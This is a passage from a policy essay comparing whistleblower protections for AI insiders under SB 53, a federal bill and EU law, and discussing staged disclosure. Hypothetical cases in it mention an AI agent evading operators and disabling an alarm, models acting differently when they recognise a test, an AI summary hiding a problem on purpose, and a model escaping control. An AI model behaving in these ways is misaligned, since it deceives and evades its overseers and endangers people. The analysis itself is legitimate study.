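Nobody yet knows how many people this definition covers. LawAI thinks it could mean anything from a small team working on catastrophic risk to a large share of a company's staff. The text gives some support to the broad reading because, for whistleblowers but not for company reports, a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that results only in loss of property. Someone who works on ordinary information security could therefore argue that they are responsible for addressing the risk of an incident. Employees have to guess whether they are covered before making a report, and a court may have to decide.

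Employees outside this group can still use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53 itself, much as Anthropic had proposed. If a company publishes a false account of its safety tests, fails to report an incident or ignores its own framework, any of its employees in California can tell the authorities.

Contractors get neither kind of protection, although LawAI thinks some who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are really employees. People who work for outside evaluators are in an even weaker position. A developer can make them sign non-disclosure agreements, and SB 53 does not stop the developer from enforcing those agreements.

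Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. An employee needs only good faith to use this process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected by the ban on retaliation. LawAI points out that an employee whose worry was honest but unreasonable could therefore use the process correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report.

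A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award legal fees if the employee wins.

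The state's own penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is small. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000, a limit that SB 53 left unchanged. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The same company could be fined up to $1 million for failing to publish a document. LawAI expects any real deterrence to come from lawsuits by whistleblowers, but they can only sue if they can afford to bring a case and wait for the result.

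### The dispute over SB 53

The most important criticism of SB 53 is that it makes employees report risks that companies should report themselves. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law leaves whistleblowers alone responsible for reporting concrete catastrophic risks from models that a company has released. The company does not have to report the specifics of a risk, update its assessment when it discovers a new risk, or act on a risk before harm occurs. The decision to warn anyone therefore falls to a vaguely defined group of employees, who may lose their jobs over it.

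This is partly overstated. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, so a danger it found beforehand should appear there in some form. It must also follow its own framework, which may well commit it to act. But Ganz and Koch are right about a danger that emerges after release. SB 53 does not make the company tell anyone about it until the company next releases a model or a substantial update, unless the danger has already become an incident or the company's framework requires some response.

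Ganz and Koch hope the Office of Emergency Services will solve the problem by giving companies detailed instructions for their assessments. The law's text gives little support for this. It requires the office to set up ways of submitting reports, but lets companies write their own frameworks and choose a reasonable schedule for summaries of internal risk. Detailed instructions would probably need another law.

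Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people than the final law does. A California Assembly committee analysis described protections for "employees and contractors", and the San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025 limited protection to covered employees. The newspaper reported that the version Newsom signed also dropped a reference to outside auditors and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name the people involved.

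Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against companies. Companies also feared for their trade secrets and did not want whistleblowers to drag them "in public or in private".

Protecting fewer people is a poor way to deal with those fears. SB 53 protects only reports made to managers, certain colleagues and authorities, so it does not license anyone to publish trade secrets. The reasonable-cause test denies protection to many unfair accusations. If companies still worried about leaks, the state could follow LawAI's suggestion and require insiders to report to one secure government office. A contractor who reports a danger to that office puts trade secrets at no greater risk than an employee who does the same. Gandhi's argument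 about the number of reports is stronger, because protecting more people would give companies and the state more reports to investigate.

Other defences are stronger. LawAI, despite its criticisms, thinks the people responsible for safety are probably the best informed and will make better reports. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees about their rights. California legislative staff who analysed the bill described its approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, so a light touch may have been necessary to get any law enacted.

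Wiener's own claims were less accurate. His office's press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, presented the bill as enacting the recommendations of the experts Newsom convened after the veto, but those experts had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as all employees. Wiener also called protecting reports about lawful practices a bold new step. The San Francisco Public Press replied that laws for aviation, cars and railways had done this for years.

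SB 53 lets covered employees report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, although the newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws incorrectly shows it as giving them no protection at that stage. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a danger would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is catastrophic, but that can still be hard to show for a kind of harm that has never happened.

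Much of the published criticism comes from a few people. Koch, who founded AIWI, wrote the article with Ganz and co-wrote LawAI's analysis of SB 53. Both have also written critiques of the federal bill. Their reading of the text is mostly sound, but their criticisms should not count as independent assessments.

### The federal proposals

Grassley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover far more people than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at almost any business that pays them for their work, with no revenue or computing threshold. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member or committee of Congress, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. They would need a reasonable belief that they were reporting one of three things:

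- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

The last of these would have covered a report of the loose security at OpenAI that Saunders described to the Senate, even if OpenAI had broken no law.

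Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide the case within 180 days, they could take it to federal court and ask for a jury. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force whistleblowers into private arbitration first.

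In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want to change it. They object mainly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An insider would have to consider the company's response as well as the danger, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In Bullock and Arnold's story, for example, the company added safeguards that its employees thought were easy to get around. Under the bill, its lawyers could argue that those safeguards were an appropriate response.

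The reasonable-belief test reduces this problem, since the employee would need only good reason to think the response was inadequate, not proof. Timing is a harder problem. If an employee discovers a danger and calls a regulator the same day, the company has not yet failed to respond. An insider who gives the earliest warning could therefore have the weakest claim. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would fix this.

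They also criticise the limit to federal law. Under the bill, an employee who told a federal regulator that a company had violated SB 53 would not count as reporting a violation unless the conduct also broke a federal law or involved a substantial and specific danger. The bill also probably does not protect a testing organisation's researchers from a developer whose model they examine under an unpaid partnership, because they have no employment or contracting relationship with the developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

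They note that the bill's remedies do not mention equity, which can be around half of an engineer's pay at a frontier developer. Courts disagree about whether lost pay includes shares that an employee has not yet earned. The bill also has no fine for retaliation, and they propose one of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the fine could reach $5 million, which is 500 times California's $10,000 maximum.

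When Grassley introduced the bill, the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no action since the referral as of June 2026.

That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the idea its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment added contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers them. The House passed its defence bill in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The committee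 did not mention AI whistleblowers in its announcement. Even if the negotiated text includes the amendment, it does not protect anyone until the bill becomes law.

A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. It was still a draft in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called it sweeping and bipartisan but ranked Grassley's bill as the strongest. Until Congress passes one of these measures, insiders have to rely on state law and on federal laws written for other purposes.

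### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, rather than creating a separate whistleblower law for AI. Under the Act's timetable, this took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, had opened a reporting channel in late 2025.

The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. It covers current and former employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which SB 53 does not. This could matter in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI and an employer could punish one for what the other reported.

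Like section 1102.5, the directive protects reports of breaches, and a danger alone is not enough. But EU law gives frontier developers more duties that they could breach. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may already be breaking the law. This prescriptive rule may therefore protect European insiders who report such a danger, as the substantial-and-specific-danger test does for people in New York.

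Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders who cannot find an expert authority at home might take their concerns to the EU channel. They might get a better hearing there, but they would risk being fired without legal protection. Member states implement the directive through national laws, which are unlikely to help a researcher fired in San Francisco, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among its protected recipients.

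### Three reports under six laws

The table compares the laws on the five choices. Every law protects at least some reports of lawbreaking, so the second column shows what else an insider can report.

| Law | Dangers reportable without a violation | Belief required | Who has protection | Main recipients | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | None | Reasonable cause | Employees | Government agencies, managers, internal investigators | Lawsuit; fine up to $10,000 |
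| SB 53 | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees; fine up to $10,000 |
| New York statute | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | Employees and contractors | Public bodies, managers | Lawsuit for reinstatement and lost pay |
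| Illinois statute | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Good faith | Employees | Government agencies, managers | Lawsuit for reinstatement and lost pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Reasonable belief | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double lost pay, damages |
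| EU directive, through the AI Act | None, but the Act makes some failures to reduce risk a violation | Reasonable grounds | Anyone with a work connection, including contractors | Internal channels, authorities | Set by national law |

Three invented cases show how much these differences matter.

**Serious help with weapons.** An employee tests an unreleased model and finds that, with a little persuasion, it gives a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company intends to release it anyway, with a filter that the employee thinks will not work. If the employee belongs to the safety team, SB 53 very probably protects a report to the Attorney General, because the law was written for this kind of danger. A product engineer who reads the same result in a shared document may not be a covered employee, and section 1102.5 would protect the engineer only if the release broke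 a law or the company's published framework. New York and Illinois would protect both people if they worked there. The federal bill would probably protect both as well, though the company would argue that the filter was an appropriate response. In the EU, the release might breach the duty to reduce systemic risk.

**A risk of 20 deaths.** An engineer finds that an AI agent running a chemical plant sometimes evades its operators' control and switches off an alarm. The engineer expects an accident that would kill about 20 people and seriously injure few others. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not cover this one, even if the engineer is a covered employee and the accident is almost certain. The threshold depends on the size of the possible disaster, so a 10 percent chance of killing 200 people could qualify, even though the expected number of deaths is also 20. Section 1102.5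 would apply if the plant or the developer was breaking another law, such as a workplace safety rule. New York and Illinois would very likely protect the engineer, and so would the federal bill if the company had failed to deal with the problem. EU protection would also depend on a breach.

**A false safety statement.** A contractor who helped test a model reads the company's public claim that the tests found no serious problems, but saw results that plainly contradict it. The company has probably violated SB 53. In California, an employee could safely report the statement under section 1102.5, but the contractor has no protection unless a court decides that they were really an employee. New York's statute would protect a contractor there if the statement broke a law or hid a substantial and specific danger, whereas Illinois' protection is for employees. The federal bill covers contractors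 too, but a violation of SB 53 would not be enough. The contractor would need to reasonably believe that the company had also broken a federal law, perhaps the ban on deceptive business practices, or had failed to deal with a danger that the tests revealed. The EU directive would cover the contractor if the false statement breached the AI Act.

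## Choosing who hears the warning: the public or a confidential authority

The argument for replacing rules with warnings depends on the public finding out about a danger, but neither SB 53 nor the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an employee who told a newspaper. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, so the state can refuse to show them to journalists. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports, but only with anonymous, combined information. The summary might show how many employees had reported dangers but not what the dangers were.

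The public could still hear the warning indirectly. Under the federal bill, an insider could tell a member of Congress, who could then describe the danger on the House or Senate floor, where the Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over what they say. But the insider couldn't control whether the member did so.

### Why an insider might need the public

An authority may not understand the warning. Very few insiders trust the government to act on reports quickly and knowledgeably, according to preliminary survey results in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. The group gave no figure, and people with grievances may have been more willing to answer. Still, insiders who expect an agency to do nothing have little reason to risk reporting to it, even if they are wrong. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) want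 every agency that receives these reports to have AI experts on staff or within easy reach.

Publicity also reaches customers, investors and legislators, who can pressure a company even when an agency has no power to stop a release.

The authority may also be partly responsible for the danger. In July 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration cancelled air marshals' missions on overnight long-distance flights to save money, shortly after briefing the marshals about a hijacking plot. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, complained to a supervisor without result, then told a reporter. After the story ran, members of Congress objected to the cancellations, and the agency reversed the decision within a day. It later fired MacLean, who won his case at the Supreme Court in 2015.

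MacLean's case also matters because Ganz and Koch do not recommend legal protection for going public on the grounds that it is "unprecedented in the US". That is roughly right for private employers, but the Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees' disclosures to anyone, including the press, unless a statute specifically forbids them or they reveal classified information. Drafters of AI bills took the "substantial and specific danger" test from this law but left out its protection for disclosures to anyone. They had some reason to, since AI companies, unlike government agencies, have competitors who could copy their work.

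Publicity can also bring witnesses together. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes Boeing employees who had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them individually. Ten more spoke publicly in 2024 after the death of a second Boeing whistleblower. A confidential office could connect such reports too, but only if all the witnesses contacted it.

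### Why secrecy is sometimes better

Companies worry that an employee could take valuable research to a competitor and call it a warning. Wilson and colleagues reply that a finding of danger is often not a trade secret. An employee can say that a model helps novices make weapons without explaining how the company trained it. They also found few whistleblowers who had harmed a company by revealing its secrets. In those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood tests did not work. This is reassuring, but current law gives people who publish trade secrets little protection, so it is weaker evidence of what people would do if the law protected them.

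A public warning can also help someone cause the harm. If an engineer had announced in 2023 that hundreds of OpenAI staff could bypass its access controls, thieves would have known whom to bribe. Publishing the exact prompts that get a model to design a pathogen would be worse. A rival state learns that something is worth trying even from a bare announcement that it is possible. And the public may panic or rush into a badly planned response.

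Most of these objections apply to only part of what an insider knows. People outside the company usually need to know that a danger exists, which model it involves and what harm it could do, but not the method an attacker would use. Insiders who withhold the method are harder to believe, though, so Ball wanted them to take their proof to an agency.

### The limits of trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects insiders from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to officials or lawyers. Insiders may also include a secret in a court filing if they file it under seal, so that the public cannot read it. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that omits it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that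 employee or contractor under the Act.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press, and it does not clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 helps a little, because an employee who suspects that a company lied about its safety tests can give the Attorney General the secret results that prove it.

Even someone who qualifies for immunity may have to prove it in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee accused of taking documents said he had given them to his lawyer to report illegal conduct. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the company's lawsuit continue because the employee had not yet established the facts that the immunity required. The Act also does not excuse breaking into files, and its wording covers trade-secret claims but does not mention breach-of-contract claims.

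Wilson and colleagues propose extending the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, but only for disclosures to lawyers and authorities. This would do companies little harm. American rules on hazardous chemicals already make employers share trade secrets with people who investigate incidents or audit safety, though employers can require confidentiality agreements.

### Would Article 15 suit AI?

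The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further than American law on private employers. Article 15 protects a person who discloses a breach publicly in any of these cases:

- The person has reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six if the authority can justify the delay.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
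- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy evidence or the authority might be colluding with the company.

People who meet these conditions may even reveal trade secrets, if they reasonably believe they must do so to expose the breach.

The part about irreversible damage suits AI well. Suppose a company plans to let anyone download a model next week, and an employee knows the model gives expert help with biological weapons. Once people have copies, the company cannot get them back. If the release would breach the AI Act, the employee would have a good case for going public immediately.

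Slower dangers are harder to justify disclosing to the public right away. An employee might think that the company's next model has a 5 percent chance of escaping its control within a year. That would be alarming, but a court might not call it imminent or manifest. The employee would then have to report to an authority and wait three months before going public, by which time the company might have released the model. The employee could go public sooner and argue that an authority without AI experts was unlikely to deal with the problem, but would risk their career if a judge disagreed.

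Article 15 also requires a breach. An American version could use the substantial-and-specific-danger test instead, which would protect more warnings. But it would need a stricter limit on what a protected disclosure can contain, because Article 15 was written for breaches in general and has no test for whether the disclosure itself would make the danger worse. An AI law could protect someone who announces that a model is dangerous, but not someone who publishes stolen weights or instructions for an attack.

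The AI Whistleblower Initiative criticised the experts who advised California for not recommending any protection for public disclosure. Koch founded that group, yet the guide he wrote with Ganz advises American legislators against such protection. Their caution may be good tactics if a broader bill would fail, but it leaves insiders unprotected if the authorities do nothing.

### What software security learned about deadlines

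Staged disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and full publicity. It means telling the people who can fix a problem before telling the public, or telling the public that a danger exists without explaining how it works. Security researchers have handled software flaws this way for decades.

A researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company or project responsible for the software (the vendor) and sets a date for publishing the details. The vendor has until then to write a patch. If it does nothing, the researcher publishes anyway. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the vendor releases a patch within the 90 days, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

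In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested whether disclosure makes vendors patch flaws faster. They combined CERT's records with data from SecurityFocus, a site where people often published flaws without waiting for the vendor. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch for an unpatched flaw at any given moment, and a second dataset gave consistent results. As a hypothetical example, if a vendor has a 1 percent chance of patching each unpatched flaw on any given day, half of its flaws will still be open after about 69 days. Raising that chance to 2.5 percent shortens the time to about 27 days.

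Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and they responded more slowly when someone other than CERT had disclosed the flaw. A warning may therefore work better when it comes from an organisation that companies already take seriously. But this was not a randomised experiment, and the flaws people chose to publish may have differed from the ones they kept quiet.

The effect on attackers is less simple. In a separate 2006 study, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang recorded attacks on computers set up as bait. On average, patched flaws drew more attacks than secret flaws or public, unpatched ones. After controlling for time, the researchers found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, but patching a secret one caused a temporary spike, perhaps because the patch revealed the flaw. A patch can therefore endanger people who have not yet installed it, which is a good reason for Project Zero's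 extra 30 days.

AI developers can't always patch a problem. Nobody may know how to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, for example, and 90 days may not be enough to find out. But within hours, a developer can delay a release or restrict who uses a model. The deadline should therefore be for deciding what to do with the model, even if a full technical solution takes much longer.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

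Anthropic and OpenAI recently used staged disclosure for a danger they had found in their own research. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses existed, posed no immediate threat and did not affect post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

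This was more orderly than the preceding week. On December 2 the NSA, the US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA also called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, and eight technology companies backed that call. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated research on the post-quantum standards, which added to the confusion.

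Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged, and an American official felt the need to say that "people don't need to hoard food." Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described an "information vacuum" that people online filled with predictions that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Secrecy about the details did not prevent panic and probably made it worse.

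The companies had good reason to withhold the method. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards, and many organisations will take longer. Publishing an attack now would expose systems that have not yet moved.

It is harder to say whether they should have named the algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collected guesses about which ones were affected. One respected cryptography engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might affect a widely used kind of elliptic-curve encryption. If experts can guess from official advice, attackers can too, and the secrecy mostly hurts organisations that don't know which systems to upgrade first. But a confirmed name would tell attackers where to concentrate. Defenders could also start upgrading without it, because the advice for all the older algorithms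 was to move to the new standards.

The choice of authority caused a separate problem because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it can have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian wanted the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST, the agency responsible for civilian standards, speaking for the government. According to Soghoian, the outsiders who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they talked. It would have been very useful that week to have an independent expert who had seen the evidence and could tell the public how worried to be.

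Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. Anthropic's pause began in October, at least a month before the government told the public anything. The NSA was also considering requiring a "first look" at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide who sees such work and when. The companies' joint statement, however, cited the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the authority that hears a warning first can also decide who hears it next, it may make a short delay permanent, so someone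 else needs to control the deadline.

Anthropic had handled less dangerous findings more openly. In July, it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks that affected no system in use, one on a proposed digital-signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher. According to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), the company shared its research on the post-quantum standards privately in November before publishing it. Knodel argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Across the three cases, Anthropic kept more secret when more people depended on the cryptography, which is a sensible principle for insiders' warnings too.

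But this case was easy in one respect, because reporting weaknesses in mathematics that everyone uses did not require either company to admit that its own product was unsafe. An insider who warns about an employer's model cannot expect the same cooperation.

### Publishing more before anyone has to warn

Insiders would have less to reveal if companies published more routinely, for example by announcing major new capabilities without explaining how they achieved them, as Ball and Kokotajlo propose. Since July 2025, the software security team Project Zero has tried announcing a flaw about a week after reporting it to the vendor. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. An AI version could name the model, the kind of danger and the date by which the company must decide what to do. That would be more useful to the public than the December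 statement, although it would also give attackers a hint.

Total research transparency, proposed as part of a plan for a US–China agreement on AI, would let anyone see nearly all of frontier developers' code, experiments and training runs, and pay to run experiments on unfinished models. The model weights, a significant part of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material would stay secret. Outside scientists could then find many dangers themselves, without waiting for an employee to risk their career by reporting them. Companies would also have less reason to race for better methods, because competitors would see them at once.

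The obvious drawback is that rivals would also see whatever is disclosed. The proposal's supporters very roughly guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic advances would leak to secret projects, compared with about 14 percent under the strictest security they considered. They accept this because they fear badly informed regulation more than secret projects. They also concede that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and that leading developers and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan. It is therefore of little help to a legislator who wants to pass something soon. The plan also needs an exception for findings like those of December, which would be dangerous to publish even if every government agreed to openness.

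### A workable order of recipients

A law could let a warning go to more people each time a recipient fails to deal with it. The deadlines below are judgements, because the software evidence supports having a deadline but does not show which one would be best for AI.

| Recipient | What the insider may disclose | When the warning goes further |
|---|---|---|
| The company, through an anonymous channel that reaches the board | Everything relevant | No acknowledgement within 7 days, no adequate response within 30, or a release due sooner |
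| A designated authority with AI experts | Everything relevant, including trade secrets | No reasoned decision within 14 days, or a conflict of interest |
| A second authority or legislative committee, advised by independent experts | Everything they need to check the claim | No reasoned decision within another 7 days |
| The public | The danger, the model, the possible harm and what people can do about it | A fix is in place, or independent experts judge that the details would help defenders more than attackers |
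| The public, in technical detail | The evidence and, if safe, the method | Not applicable |

An insider who used every step would wait at most 51 days before going public. Insiders should also be free to go to the authority first, as American and EU law already allow. Doing so would reduce the wait to 21 days. Insiders should never publish some methods, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

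The law should let an insider go straight to the public only if the harm could happen before an authority could act and publicity could plausibly prevent or reduce it. MacLean would have qualified, because the unguarded flights were days away and the agency could put marshals back on them. An engineer worried about loose security usually would not, because announcing the weakness might attract thieves.

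The hardest case arises when two authorities have examined an insider's warning and rejected it with reasons. If the law still protected the insider for going public, anyone whose warning was rejected could publish confidential information. Without that protection, a correct warning could stay secret because both authorities had made the same mistake. Denying protection seems better if the authorities' experts are independent and have seen all the evidence. If they depend on the company or the government for access, the insider should keep the right to go public.

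## Getting insiders to notice a danger and report it

Deadlines for authorities are no use if nobody inside the company reports the danger. An insider has to notice a problem, recognise that it is dangerous, and decide that reporting it is worth the personal risk. Research on corporate fraud suggests that insiders often stay silent, and employees at a frontier developer can lose more by speaking up than people in most jobs.

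### Who is in a position to notice

Some dangers are obvious to many staff. By Saunders' account, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls, and so had a chance to notice how loose they were. Other dangers become visible only when someone combines facts that different teams hold. Suppose one team learns that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, while another team uses test results to decide how much freedom the model gets inside the company. Neither has much reason for alarm until it hears from the other. The first half of this example is realistic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios story, that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, called models knowing they are in a test "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

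The number of people who can see such a danger falls quickly as the number of facts they need to know rises. In a hypothetical company with 3,000 staff, a tenth of them know each relevant fact. If knowing one fact makes a person no more likely to know another, about 30 people know both of any two facts and only about three know all of any three. Restricting internal access to prevent theft is usually a good idea, but it reduces these numbers further.

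AI systems also do much of the work that people used to do at these companies. People who run experiments by hand tend to notice when one behaves oddly, but if they instead read an AI system's summary of a hundred experiments, they know only what the summary includes. If the system left out a problem, by mistake or on purpose, perhaps no human saw it. Having fewer witnesses also makes a report less likely. If each witness has an independent 30 percent chance of reporting a danger, going from five witnesses to two cuts the chance of any report from about 83 percent to 51 percent.

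A company can reduce this problem by assigning someone to look for dangers and giving them access to every team's results and the raw records behind the summaries. SB 53's narrow protection suits that arrangement fairly well because it covers the people responsible for assessing the risk, but it does much less for an engineer on another team who stumbles on the missing fact.

Insiders probably find familiar risks easier to notice than to report. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. A new kind of danger may be harder to recognise.

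### Who exposed corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed about 17 percent, more than either auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (7 percent), whose job it was to look. But among the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said that as a result they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

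In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how much fraud goes undetected. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made any existing fraud more likely to come out. By comparing these companies with others, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, and that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

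If the two estimates are combined, employees may have exposed very roughly 6 percent of all frauds. That is a poor record for a warning system, especially since fraud was illegal and federal law gave employees of public companies some protection for reporting it from 2002. AI insiders may be more willing to report a danger that could kill them and their families than accountants are to report false invoices. But an AI researcher may only suspect that a model is dangerous, whereas an accountant who finds false invoices knows that they are false.

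### Thirty people who spoke

The most detailed evidence on why people report comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri typically spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about it. Where the record was unclear, the paper gives a range, so "57 to 67 percent" means 17 definite cases and three possible ones.

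The typical whistleblower was in their mid-forties, well educated and doing well in a large organisation. At least 90 percent were insiders, and at least two-thirds first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent of the whistleblowers eventually reported the problem outside it. People generally seem to go public, or to an authority, after their employer has disappointed them.

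At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's figures had a moral motive. A third or more also had a grudge, and 27 percent had some financial motive. Companies like to point out that a whistleblower is disgruntled. The figures suggest that this is often true but is little evidence of whether the warning is correct.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the insiders suffered retaliation, which included unjust dismissal in 20 to 30 percent of cases. Four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of about half, although it helped a few. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in at least 13 of the 30 cases, social pressure in at least 14, and doubt that anyone would act in at least 12. That doubt deserves more attention from lawmakers, because banning retaliation cannot fix it.

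Beri and Baker acknowledge that everyone in their sample spoke out, and that most became famous for it. The cases therefore can't show how many others were kept silent by the fears these people overcame. Retaliation may also be overrepresented, because a fired whistleblower makes a better news story. The sample almost certainly underrepresents anonymity. Only four of the 30 sought it, whereas the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has collected accounts from AI and big technology companies that include six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports.

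### Whether money changes anything

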